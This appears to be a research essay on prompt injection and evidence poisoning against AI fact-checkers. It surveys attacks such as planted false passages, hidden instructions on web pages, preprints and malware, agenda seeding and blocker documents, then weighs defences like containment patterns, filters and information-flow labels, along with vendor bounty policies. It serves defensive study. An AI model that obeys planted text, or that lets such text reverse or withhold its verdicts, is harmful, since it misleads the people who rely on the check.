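Operators could try to remove false evidence before the model reads it, but filters that look for unnatural text do badly. One such filter uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, but planted and honest passages had heavily overlapping scores in tests by He and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tried a classifier trained to recognise fake news, and it labelled nearly all their planted passages as real. When they had a model judge each passage separately and took a majority vote, the attack often became more effective.

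Comparing passages with one another works somewhat better. Fact2Fiction produces several texts with the same aim, and these may resemble each other more than independent pages do. He and colleagues tested a filter that removes groups of suspiciously similar passages. At a 1% budget, it reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate on DEFAME from 42.4% to 26.0%, and PoisonedRAG's from 33.5% to 10.0%. The filter weakened Fact2Fiction less, probably because that attack spreads its false evidence over different questions.

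Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, start from the opposite assumption. Their filter, GLAD, treats honest passages as the ones that resemble each other and planted passages as the odd ones out. It represents each of the k retrieved passages as a list of numbers, v, that captures its meaning, and calculates the average similarity of passage i to the others:

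coherence(i) = [1 / (k − 1)] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over every other passage j

Suppose two of three passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the third. The first two each have a coherence of 0.7, while the third has 0.5 and looks the most suspicious. GLAD combines the coherence score with a comparison of the words and two-word phrases in each passage, then keeps the ten least suspicious of 20 retrieved passages.

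Qazi and colleagues had a language model write five misleading sentences for each training claim in two datasets. GLAD caught 70–86% of the planted sentences that the search returned. RAGDefender, a rival, caught only 27–38%. Its designers had reported 94% against a different kind of attack, in which a program optimised passages for the search engine and often made them incoherent, whereas the sentences planted here were fluent. A filter that discarded ten of the 20 passages at random would catch about half of the planted ones, so GLAD's result is less impressive than it first appears. However, GLAD had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack.

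Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the evidence used to train the classifier and tested it on claims with clean evidence, so the experiment doesn't show planted text changing a verdict at the time of checking. Training on the contaminated evidence lowered the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, by as much as 46.9%. GLAD recovered 73–80% of the loss on the dataset where the damage was greatest. We can infer little from these results about how a false page would affect a language model that reads it while checking a claim. The attackers also wrote their sentences without knowing about the filter, and Qazi and colleagues say the most important next test is against an attacker who adapts to it.

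Any filter that removes outliers works only if most of the retrieved passages are honest. With an 8% budget, Fact2Fiction's texts made up 95.1% of what DEFAME retrieved, so an outlier would usually have been an honest passage. Even a small attack could cause the same problem if honest evidence is scarce. In the tap-water case, the university laboratory may be the only source that measured the lead, and its report would then be the outlier.

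## What limits on tools and data leave open in fact-checking

A filter for false evidence has to estimate which passages someone planted. Containment doesn't depend on that estimate, because it limits what a manipulated model can do, however it was manipulated. But the tap-water checker has few capabilities to limit, and the water company's text can still affect its verdict under nearly every measure.

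### Counting the checker's powers

The checker has at most two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. It reads untrusted content and arguably communicates externally, because its searches and page requests leave the system, but it holds no private data.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, the checker again has at most two of the three properties, so it may run unsupervised. It has [A], untrustworthy inputs, and arguably [C], external communication, but not [B], access to private data or sensitive systems. The operator could even remove [C] by replacing the live web with a store of pages collected in advance, but Fact2Fiction reversed verdicts by planting false evidence in such stores.

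A claim can itself be sensitive, so saying that the checker has no secrets is a slight simplification. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that search providers and network observers can see an agent's queries. This might matter to a reporter checking an unpublished allegation, but hiding the queries would not protect the verdict.

Luo and colleagues survey agents that search the web over many rounds and write a report with citations. These agents mostly just read, so the harm comes mainly from what their reports say. The survey lists two separate security goals. Control-flow integrity means that web content does not hijack the agent's planning or tool calls. Integrity of evidence and conclusions means that planted claims do not sway the findings. A fact-checker can keep control of its planning and tool calls and still reach a verdict swayed by planted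 claims.

The operator could also remove [A] by letting the checker read only approved sources, much as Meta's inbox assistant can read only mail from trusted senders. A list containing the health department and the university would keep out the company's page, along with the hidden order and the invented retest. This is a real defence, but someone has to choose suitable sources for every subject, and the checker would lose access to the best map of the pipes. The checker also could not have used the Reserve Bank of India's website to refute the banknote rumour unless the bank was on the list.

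Approved sites may also publish text by strangers. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called WARP, which rewrites about 13 words on one user-editable page that often appears in search results. Agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. An operator who approves a popular forum or encyclopedia exposes the fact-checker to edits like these.

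### A plan fixed in advance

Under plan-then-execute, the checker would write its questions and search queries and decide how many pages to open before reading any pages, so the company's page could not trigger a new search or end the work early. The verdict is still as exposed as the text of the emailed schedule in the earlier example, because the plan can include the step of judging the pages but can't specify the answer.

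Fixing the searches in advance does have value. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent's later queries depend on what it has already read, so a page can steer the research. They exploited this with "agenda seeding", in which the attacker gives no instructions and only introduces a made-up standard for comparing the options. They ran 3,520 research sessions in a sandbox. Agenda seeding made the attacker's choice the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while prompt injection had almost no effect under the same budget. Injection detection and anchoring the agent to the user's original query both failed against agenda seeding.

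These were recommendations rather than verdicts, but the water company could try something similar, such as inventing an "exposure-adjusted lead index" on which the old town scores well. A checker with a fixed plan would not search for more pages about the index, but it would still read about it on the company's page and might accept it as the right measure.

A fixed plan also makes some lies harder to catch. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to an assistant that queries databases, they note that the model can no longer judge whether the data it found is enough to answer the question. In the tap-water example, looking for the laboratory's own report is the obvious way to check the reported retest, but the model can't plan that search because it fixes its plan before reading about the retest.

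If the designer included a general step, such as looking up the original source of every measurement, the search terms would come from the page being checked. The company could name a laboratory whose website it also controls, and the checker would collect a second false page while following its plan exactly.

The post that contains the claim needs separate treatment because it may also carry a planted order. Context minimisation could help by reducing the post to a one-sentence claim and deleting the rest before the system judges the evidence. The order would be gone by the final step, but it could already have distorted the wording of the claim. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms and then discards the patient's message. Planted text in the message can still corrupt the summary.

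### A separate reader for each page

With map-reduce, five copies of the model would each read one page and classify it as supporting the claim, refuting it or having no bearing on it. Ordinary code would combine the answers. An instruction injected into the company's page could not make the model disregard the university's measurements, because the copy reading the measurements would not receive the company's page. The instruction could still make the copy reading the company's page answer "refutes".

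Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of error when the task is sorting invoices, where it adds one extra file to an email. All the genuine invoices still arrive, and someone in accounts will probably look at the extra file before paying anything.

In a fact-check, the reader's answer feeds directly into the verdict. The university may be the only other source with measurements, so a false "refutes" could be half the relevant evidence. It might change the verdict from "supported" to "conflicting evidence", or to "refuted" if the code gives priority to the latest measurement. Usually nobody rechecks the pages before the user reads the verdict.

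The reason for accepting the error in the invoice case, that the attacker could have submitted a real invoice instead, doesn't apply to fact-checking either. A real invoice meets the test. The water company has no evidence that the lead is within the limit, because the lead exceeds it, so its alternative to a hidden instruction is to publish a lie. A designer who accepts any effect that ordinary content could have had therefore also accepts any effect that a lie could have had.

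The hidden order may even be better for the company than a public statement about a retest, because a resident or regulator could read the statement and ask to see the results. The order can produce the same "refutes" verdict from a page whose visible text is entirely accurate.

Separating the readers makes it harder to combine evidence, which fact-checking often requires. Suppose the health department's page gives a limit of 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the university's page reports 14. Neither page alone is enough to support the claim, so the readers would have to extract the two numbers for ordinary code to compare. If the reader of the company's page then returns a measurement of 4, the code can confirm that this is a number in the right format, but not that anyone measured it.

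### Recommending products and ranking candidates

Like fact-checking, two of the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues end in a judgment, which makes them closer to it than the invoice example is. One is the product recommender, where only the advice needs protection.

One proposed design uses map-reduce so that a review affects only the product it describes and no single review has too much influence. A dishonest review can still overpraise its own product.

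One possible defence for a model that recommends products is to make it quote a review for each advantage and drawback it lists. The quotations help a user check why the model recommended a product, but they may not explain why it passed over another, so an attack that discredits a rival product could go unnoticed. Attackers can also study which passages the model quotes and write new reviews that it is likely to quote. Fact2Fiction exploits a fact-checker's published justification in much the same way.

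The other case study is an assistant that screens job applications. An applicant might hide an order to rank them first, or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through four designs:

- One model reads all the CVs together. They call this highly vulnerable.
- A search program ranks the CVs by their similarity to the job requirements. No language model reads the raw CVs, so a hidden order has no effect. If a model then summarises the best matches, the danger returns, and an applicant can use the public job advertisement to write a CV that gets that far.
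- A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or gives a score. The system ranks the results.
- A privileged model writes a template for the summary, such as a sentence saying how many more years of experience the best candidate has. Quarantined models supply the numbers from each CV.

The third design protects the other candidates, because one CV can't change how a model reads the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that a malicious CV can still improve its own ranking. In the fourth design, planted text can make a quarantined model report experience the applicant doesn't have, and they suggest showing the user the passages behind each answer.

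Restricting a CV's influence to its own candidate is useful because the employer has a separate question about each person. The protection is imperfect even in hiring, since a falsely promoted candidate takes someone else's place on the shortlist, though an interview may expose the problem. But the five pages about tap water all bear on a single question. Anything that gives the company's page more weight counts against the university's measurements, so the designer can't restrict the company's influence to a separate item.

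### A quarantined reader with four possible answers

In the dual LLM pattern, a privileged model would plan the searches, while a quarantined model would read the pages and store its verdict in a variable that ordinary software would show to the user. The company's text could never reach the privileged model, but that protection achieves little here because the quarantined model decides the verdict and reads everything the company wrote.

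In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks FIDES to look up a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4. A quarantined model examines the ratings and reviews and answers "true". The planner reads only that answer, then makes the booking. The example involves no attack, but if a planted review produced a false "true", a policy that trusts yes-or-no answers would still allow the booking.

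A designer can similarly limit the fact-checker to AVeriTeC's four labels. A choice among them carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, which is enough to express any verdict the company might want.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested fixed answers in a comparable setting. Security teams use language models to sort records of network activity, and intruders write parts of those records, for instance through the web addresses they request. The model had no tools and could not change records. It either labelled each record as benign, suspicious or malicious, or summarised it. The attacker wanted the model to make an intrusion look harmless.

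The researchers planted text in 120 malicious records for each test. In one attack, they falsely presented the text as having the authority of the security staff. In another, they imitated the end of the record and added a reassuring conclusion. The table shows each attack's success rate on the task where it worked best.

| Defence | False authority, labelling | Imitated record ending, summarising |
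|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Marking the record's fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 33% | 38% |

Fixed answers made summaries safer, but attacks on labels succeeded more often than with marking alone. The margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that with fewer answers available, the model's deference to the supposed authority pushed more decisions towards "benign", but they didn't test this separately. The experiment used only GPT-4o-mini and synthetic records, and newer models may do better. It shows that an attacker can change a label even when the model has no tools and can't write free text.

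In the undefended summaries, the model left out the attack or played it down, and almost never used the explicit label "benign." An operator who monitored only the labels would have missed nearly all of these successful injections. A fact-checker's justification could mislead readers in the same way while the verdict stayed correct.

### Labels that treat every verdict alike

Information-flow control would mark the user's request as trusted (T) and the five web pages as untrusted (U). Since the verdict draws on all of them, its label is

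T ⊔ U ⊔ U ⊔ U ⊔ U ⊔ U = U

The label is the same whether or not the company planted anything. It records that outsiders could have influenced the verdict, which is true of every verdict based on the web.

FIDES doesn't normally check replies to the user, so it would deliver a corrupted verdict. The evaluation by Costa and colleagues includes a similar case, an AgentDojo attack that tries to make a travel assistant tell the user that a particular place is gorgeous and worth a visit. They say FIDES does not protect against this because the attack neither changes the planner's course nor reveals private data. They report that FIDES stopped every attack, but they don't count this kind as a successful injection.

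They add that a stricter policy could prevent such attacks by accepting only text from trusted sources, but it might make the system much less useful. Their other results give an idea of the loss. When they required trusted data for consequential tool calls, the share of banking tasks completed by a basic agent that reads everything directly fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. On tasks in the messaging app Slack, it fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. A fact-checker that applied the rule to verdicts would lose everything it drew from the open web and so would deliver no verdicts, true or false.

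The standard way for security engineers to get around such rules is endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as allowing selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose, and notes that deciding when to do so safely is a longstanding problem. A fact-checker would have to endorse some verdicts to be useful. Its operator would need a test for choosing them, but the available tests don't measure whether a verdict is true.

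One option is to run each page through a prompt injection detector and mark the pages that pass as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that it can weaken the guarantees. The detector might catch the company's hidden instruction, but the invented retest contains no instruction, so it would pass and count as trusted evidence.

Endorsing short answers, as FIDES can, would be even less selective. All four verdict labels are short, so the policy would endorse a wrong verdict as readily as a correct one.

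The operator could instead require proof of who published a page, but the water company's page would pass because the company publishes the retest under its own name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is correct.

Prudentia asks the user to vouch for untrusted data, which works when the user recognises an email from a colleague. But someone who asks whether the tap water is safe usually has no basis for vouching for a laboratory result. A professional fact-checker could first investigate the page reporting the result, but that is the work the system was supposed to save. An endorsement rule that let through only true verdicts would itself have to be a reliable fact-checker.

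More detailed labels can still help the reader. The set-of-writers labels that Costa and colleagues describe would list the water company among the possible influences on the verdict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests measuring influence by removing an input and seeing how the agent's behaviour changes. If removing the company's page switches the verdict from "refuted" to "supported", the checker could include that in its report.

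That would be much more informative than an "untrusted" warning on every answer. It would not prove a fault, though, because the correct verdict on the banknote rumour also depended on a single page from an interested party. Attackers can also adapt. Luo and colleagues found that tagging material with its origin preserved research quality, but attackers could get round the tags by planting bait on several sites.

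### Where containment earns its place

Containment reduces what the company can do with one page. Without it, a hidden order might make the checker search for material that discredits the university, much as planted text made Bing Chat look for evidence against *The New York Times*. The order might also change how the model reads the other four pages. A fixed plan prevents the redirected search, and separate readers keep the page from affecting how the others are read. The company then has to rely on the weight of its own page or plant more pages. Planting more takes more effort and may be easier to notice.

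Fixed labels protect whoever uses the answer next, because a free-text justification could carry a fraudulent link to the reader or an instruction to another AI system that takes the fact-check as input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this danger in their design principle, which says that a restricted agent's output should not manipulate what agents do later. An operator who wants both this protection and justifications could use ordinary code to assemble the justifications from fixed sentences and approved links, though they would be less useful to readers.

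The case for containment is much stronger when a fact-checker has more powers than the one in this example. A checker connected to a newsroom's unpublished drafts and the names of its confidential sources would hold private data, read untrusted pages and send web requests, which together make up the lethal trifecta. A checker that posts its answers from a public account could publish an attacker's message under the operator's name. One with a memory could save a planted statement that the water company is always reliable and apply it to later claims. Luo and colleagues note that recent research products can send emails, fill in forms and write code, so a checker built on one of them may have these powers even if fact-checking doesn't require them.

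The table applies each measure to the original tap-water checker.

| Measure | What it stops | What still reaches the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping private data away from the checker | Theft of that data | The hidden order and the invented retest |
| Rule of Two | Unsupervised use of all three risky properties | The hidden order and the invented retest |
| Approved sources only | Pages from publishers not on the list | Planted text on approved sites, and gaps left by excluded evidence |
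| Plan-then-execute | Searches that a page triggers or redirects | Everything on the pages the plan selects |
| Context minimisation | Orders in the original post, once the system deletes it | A claim that the post's text has already distorted |
| Map-reduce | One page changing how the model reads another | A false answer or number from the company's page |
| Dual LLM | Planted text reaching the model that controls the tools | The quarantined model's false conclusion |
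| Fixed labels | Smuggled links, instructions and other free text | Any false verdict on the list of labels |
| Blocking untrusted verdicts | Every corrupted verdict | Nothing, but correct verdicts are lost too |
| Endorsement | Verdicts that fail the operator's test | False verdicts that pass it |

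## Whether a wrong verdict is a security harm

Containment leaves several routes to a false verdict open, and an operator might reasonably accept them. The large AI vendors mostly exclude wrong answers from their bug bounty programmes. If they are right, verdict integrity is a matter of product quality that security teams can leave to others.

### The case for calling it an ordinary error

AI fact-checkers make many mistakes without an attacker's help. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied people's requests to Grok and Perplexity on X during 2025. As part of this, they compared Grok 3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. According to the summary in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. A sceptic can conclude that many claims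 have no undisputed verdict for an attacker to corrupt. A resident who wrongly reads that the tap water is safe also suffers the same harm whether the cause was an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake.

A fact-checker's verdict comes with reasons and often with links, so a doubtful reader can check the sources and reject it, while someone whose password has leaked has no comparable chance to intervene. A wrong verdict does damage only if someone believes it and acts on it, so at least one human decision comes between the attack and the harm.

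Vendors also have a practical reason. A security report normally leads to a fix in a particular piece of software, but a wrong answer may have no such fix. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain that Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons record details, such as the model version, that Google's staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) states that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. A company that paid for reports of wrong answers would presumably also receive many reports of ordinary mistakes.

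### How vendors classify manipulated output

Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. The rules for these payments and the scales vendors use to rate severity are the clearest public record of what each company counts as a security harm.

Microsoft's scale, the most detailed, rates a prompt injection as "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to "Important". The same table lists the ability to "influence or manipulate the generated output" as a possible impact, but Microsoft assesses content problems separately, as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". One of its content categories, Information Integrity, covers untrue or partial material produced to "deceive or manipulate public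 understanding". A corrupted verdict could fit that description, so Microsoft might well investigate it.

Microsoft probably wouldn't pay for the report. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $250 and $30,000, and lists content-related issues among those that typically earn nothing. It also excludes prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". The water company's hidden order does affect other users, so whether this exclusion applies depends on whether a false answer is a "security impact", which is the question in dispute. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that the company would deal immediately with an injection that harms other users, but if an injection only makes the AI "behave slightly differently", he would first ask whether it meets the bar for a bounty.

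The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers text planted by a third party if, at least half the time, it tricks a user's agent into "performing a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information". OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they offer "direct paths to user harm" and have a discrete fix. OpenAI (2025) has a separate policy for entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software and data, but excludes flaws of model "behavior or content", such as hallucinations. Integrity in this policy refers to the systems, software and stored data, not to a model's answers.

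Anthropic makes much the same distinction. Its bounty rules of May 2026 cover only its infrastructure and code and exclude "issues related to model content and responses". Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, has a similar exclusion. Both documents give an email address for reports about the models' safety.

Google once came closer to covering verdicts. Its October 2023 criteria included injections into tools where "the response is used to make decisions that directly affect victim users" (Google, 2023). A fact-checker that advises people about their drinking water arguably meets that test. The criteria excluded factual errors that users produce in their own sessions. In October 2025 Google started a separate programme for AI flaws, which pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New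 AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The article's list of covered attacks has no entry for decisions that affect users.

At least one programme, 0din, pays for reports of this kind of manipulation. It covers models from several developers and offers $5,000 for "Content Manipulation", which it defines as injecting harmful or misleading elements into data that a model consumes or produces. That is a third of its payment for extracting a model's weights and fifty times its payment for extracting a hidden prompt.

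The four vendors therefore classify injections mainly by their consequences. Microsoft could rate the flaw Critical if the water company's hidden instruction made a user's Copilot assistant forward private mail, but it would be a content issue if the instruction changed an answer from "supported" to "refuted". All four vendors ask for reports of wrong answers through some other channel, so they do not necessarily consider such answers harmless. But a researcher who finds a reliable way to reverse verdicts can expect little or no money for it, so fewer people probably look for one.

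### What an attacker adds to ordinary error

Comparing an injected verdict with an ordinary mistake ignores that the attacker chooses which claim the fact-checker gets wrong. Suppose a fact-checker is right about 800 of 1,000 claims, and the water company reverses one of the correct verdicts. Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 79.9%, which nobody monitoring the average would notice. But everyone who asks about lead in the old town now gets the wrong answer because the company profits from it.

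Ordinary errors can be systematic too, but no interested party decides where they fall. Similarly, a faulty disk that corrupts an account balance might cost a bank as much on a given day as a customer who finds a way to edit their own balance. The bank would still treat the customer as a security problem, because the customer will do it again and will choose the direction of the change. For the same reason, a fact-checker's accuracy in a test without attackers is a poor predictor of its accuracy on claims that somebody wants it to get wrong.

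The company also has to publish its page only once. How many people the page reaches depends on how they use fact-checkers, and researchers have good data on this from X. In an early version of their paper, Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In a later version, they counted 1,555,275.

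Most of these exchanges have few readers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. Users wanted something verified in 17.8% of the exchanges and wanted information in another 36.6%, and 76.8% of users called on Grok just once. Wack and Warren's later data contain 36,675 requests about 29,294 different posts, or about 1.25 per post, but they sampled only a tenth of the matching requests and so missed most of the repeats.

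A single reversed verdict on X therefore usually misleads only a few people. The argument from reach is stronger for a claim that many people ask about separately, under different posts or in private chats, because the same planted page can turn up in each search. A claim that a city's tap water contains lead could easily be one of these.

### Whether readers can check the answer

Grok often gives readers on X no source to open, which weakens the sceptic's assumption that they will check the sources and correct a wrong verdict. Wack and Warren looked at Grok's answers to verification requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. A language model classified the answers, so the shares are approximate, but they would have to be very wrong for users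 to be able to check most verdicts.

A system that cites every page, like the hypothetical tap-water checker, does better on this point. But a link still doesn't help much against a hidden instruction, because a reader who follows it sees an accurate page about pipes and has no reason to suspect anything.

Other people might catch the error instead, through X's Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and X displays the ones that raters find helpful. But 84.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample had no note, and only 3.3% had one on display, which is about one post for every thirty Grok answers.

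X also displays only Community Notes that call a post misleading. It never displays notes that confirm a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in this study. A note under a false post can therefore contradict Grok when planted text makes it accept the post, but no displayed note can confirm a true post that planted text makes Grok reject, which is the outcome the water company wants. Volunteers could put a note on Grok's own reply, but notes on replies are very rare. Only one of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about had a displayed note.

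People ask Grok to check true posts about as often as false ones. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. To check these verdicts, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts. Among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. An attacker who wants to discredit accurate information would therefore find many readers who already doubt it.

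### What AI verdicts do to belief and sharing

A false verdict is harmless if readers ignore it, so answering the sceptic also requires evidence that verdicts change minds. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues, AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which system had produced the check, their responses to Grok, but not to Perplexity, divided along party lines.

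The effect of wrong verdicts is more directly relevant, and the main evidence is older. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), Matthew DeVerna of Indiana University and colleagues showed people political news headlines, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT, and measured belief and willingness to share. The experiment had 2,159 participants, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. The researchers preregistered their analysis and randomly assigned participants to conditions.

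ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, partly because of its mistakes. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. But the fact-checks also made people more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled correctly.

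Nobody attacked the system in this experiment, but an attacker could aim for either kind of mistake. In the water company example, "refuted" would label a true claim false. The finding about uncertainty suggests that an attacker may not need to reverse the verdict on a false story, because changing it from "refuted" to "not enough evidence" could make the story more believable. However, the model was an early one, and participants judged headlines a researcher showed them. People who call on a fact-checker because they already doubt a post may react differently.

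AI fact-checks may also affect behaviour. An experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) showed 1,450 Republican respondents a simulated social media feed that they could interact with as they would on a real platform. The posts endorsed statements Donald Trump had actually made, most of them false. The researcher concluded that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts. An incorrect verdict might likewise reduce engagement with a true post, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

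These studies support treating the reader's belief as the attack's effect on the world. In a data theft the model sends the data itself, while in an attack on a verdict it only writes a sentence, which the reader then acts on by drinking the water, sharing the post or voting. The sceptic is right that this human decision reduces the harm, because some readers will doubt the answer. But it doesn't remove the harm, just as fraud is still harmful even though the victim has to be persuaded before any money moves.

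### A verdict that becomes a label

Sometimes a platform acts on the verdict before any reader sees it. X now lets AI systems write Community Notes. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a three-month test in which one such system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, competing with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X displays a note beneath a post for everyone who sees it, so a successfully manipulated note would reach a much larger audience than a reply from Grok.

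These systems are designed to read text from strangers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one of them. The model has to fetch the thread and the top comments and work out how other people interpret the post, including whether they treat it as a joke. It can then use the comments to decide what to search for. If it doesn't find enough evidence, it returns an empty result.

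That gives an attacker two ways to protect a false post without access to the system. A group of accounts could fill the comments with laughter so that the model takes the post for satire, or could steer the search towards questions that turn up nothing useful. Either might result in no note, which leaves nothing for anyone to notice. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* presents these instructions as part of a test of the system's usefulness, and these attacks on them are speculative. Human raters also assess AI-written notes before they reach the public, which protects against a false note but not against a missing one.

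The label in this example is close to the actions that vendors already count as security harms. If an outsider plants text that makes software attach a warning to a post, or fail to attach one, the outsider has changed what the platform does. Google's 2023 wording about decisions that directly affect victims would cover at least some of these cases.

### Attacks on other AI judges

Like AI fact-checkers, AI peer reviewers mainly produce judgments, and people have attacked them outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research preprints from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white text or tiny type, told any AI system reading the paper to review it favourably. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot.

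The hidden text proves that people tried to influence AI-assisted peer review, but not that they succeeded. The manuscript alone can't show whether a reviewer gave it to a model or whether the score would otherwise have been lower.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious program containing a message that told AI analysts to ignore their earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. The attack failed on both models Check Point tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The program appeared to be an unfinished prototype.

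Advertising review is a third target. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with hidden instructions telling an AI ad-review system to approve the page. As with the preprints, the hidden text is good evidence that someone meant to manipulate the system, but poor evidence that the attempt worked. Testing that would require the system's decisions on the page with and without the hidden text.

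All three attackers wanted only a favourable judgment, so the motive that verdict integrity assumes is real. One attack is known to have failed, and the outcomes of the other two are unknown. Laboratory attacks on similar judges have been far more successful, but those researchers could see the result of every attempt.

### The record against fact-checkers

The known cases closest to fact-checking involve Grok, which people use to check facts. Guardio's *Prompt Inception*, an article by a security company's research team, describes a real, coordinated campaign that made Grok serve malicious links at scale. The attackers arranged the context around a post and then asked Grok an innocent question, such as where a video came from. But they wanted to spread links, and no verdict on a claim changed.

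In one of their own demonstrations, Guardio's researchers put an instruction in invisible characters at the start of an ordinary-looking message, and Grok answered that Elon Musk would be the next president of the United States. They got a similar effect with text inside an image. Grok seemed to read the image from top to bottom and was more likely to obey an instruction that came before the relevant part of the picture. Text hidden in an image reached the model in most attempts, but the model didn't always treat it as a command.

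In these tests, the researchers supplied the hidden text and asked the question themselves. The tests show that Grok could read and follow text that people can't see, but they don't cover the harder part of a real attack, in which the instruction has to be on someone else's page, turn up in a search, and outweigh the other results. The 2023 demonstration in which Bing Chat denied that Einstein won a Nobel Prize was closer to a real attack because the instruction was on a web page, but the researchers had deliberately opened that page in the browser.

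None of these cases is a confirmed real-world instance of a planted instruction reversing a fact-checker's verdict. The large studies of Grok on X don't contain one either, but they measured how people use the bot and how often it is right, and did not search the cited pages for hidden text. By contrast, data theft by prompt injection has been documented repeatedly in real products, though researchers, not criminals, found many of the cases.

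No case has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that nobody has used prompt injection to change a verdict. A stolen file may show up in a server's logs, while a reversed verdict looks like one of the many errors that fact-checkers make. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need a copy of the page as the model saw it, proof that the model read it, and repeated runs with and without the planted text to rule out chance. Outsiders can rarely prove that the model read a page, since Grok seldom names its sources, and the attacker can delete the hidden line once it has worked. The vendors hold records that could show whether an attack occurred, but under their present rules a report of a wrong verdict would usually go to the model-quality team, which has less reason to look for an attacker.

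## Threat models that fit fact-checking

With no confirmed attack to copy, anyone who tests a fact-checker has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. A threat model is a record of that decision, covering the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources. For fact-checking, it should also include when the attacker acts.

The usual agent tests, such as AgentDojo, use a threat model designed for assistants that can take actions. They count an attack as successful if the agent makes a tool call the user didn't ask for, but an attack can change a fact-checker's verdict without such a call.

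| Field | Usual agent test | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An unwanted tool call | The opposite verdict, a withheld verdict or a misleading justification |
| Position | Author of text in a tool result | Author of the claim or of a page the search may find |
| Budget | Planted text, sometimes with many attempts | The passages, pages or publishers the attacker controls |
| Knowledge | Varies, but real attackers rarely see the agent's replies | Often the system's earlier verdict and its reasons |
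| Timing | While the agent works on a task | Before a check, or before the system stores a verdict |
| Measure | Whether the call took place | How verdicts differ from those in repeated clean runs |

### Goals other than the opposite verdict

The water company gains even if the checker only answers "not enough evidence", and the company may not have to lie to get that answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small open model that was given three passages per question and told to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". When all three passages were true but off topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it was right 83.7% of the time.

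An attacker could apparently silence such a model by crowding out the useful passages with accurate ones about something else. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that needs only one "blocker" document to make a system refuse to answer a particular question. A refusal may be what someone attacking a fact-checker wants, though a test for forbidden tool calls would count it as a failed attack.

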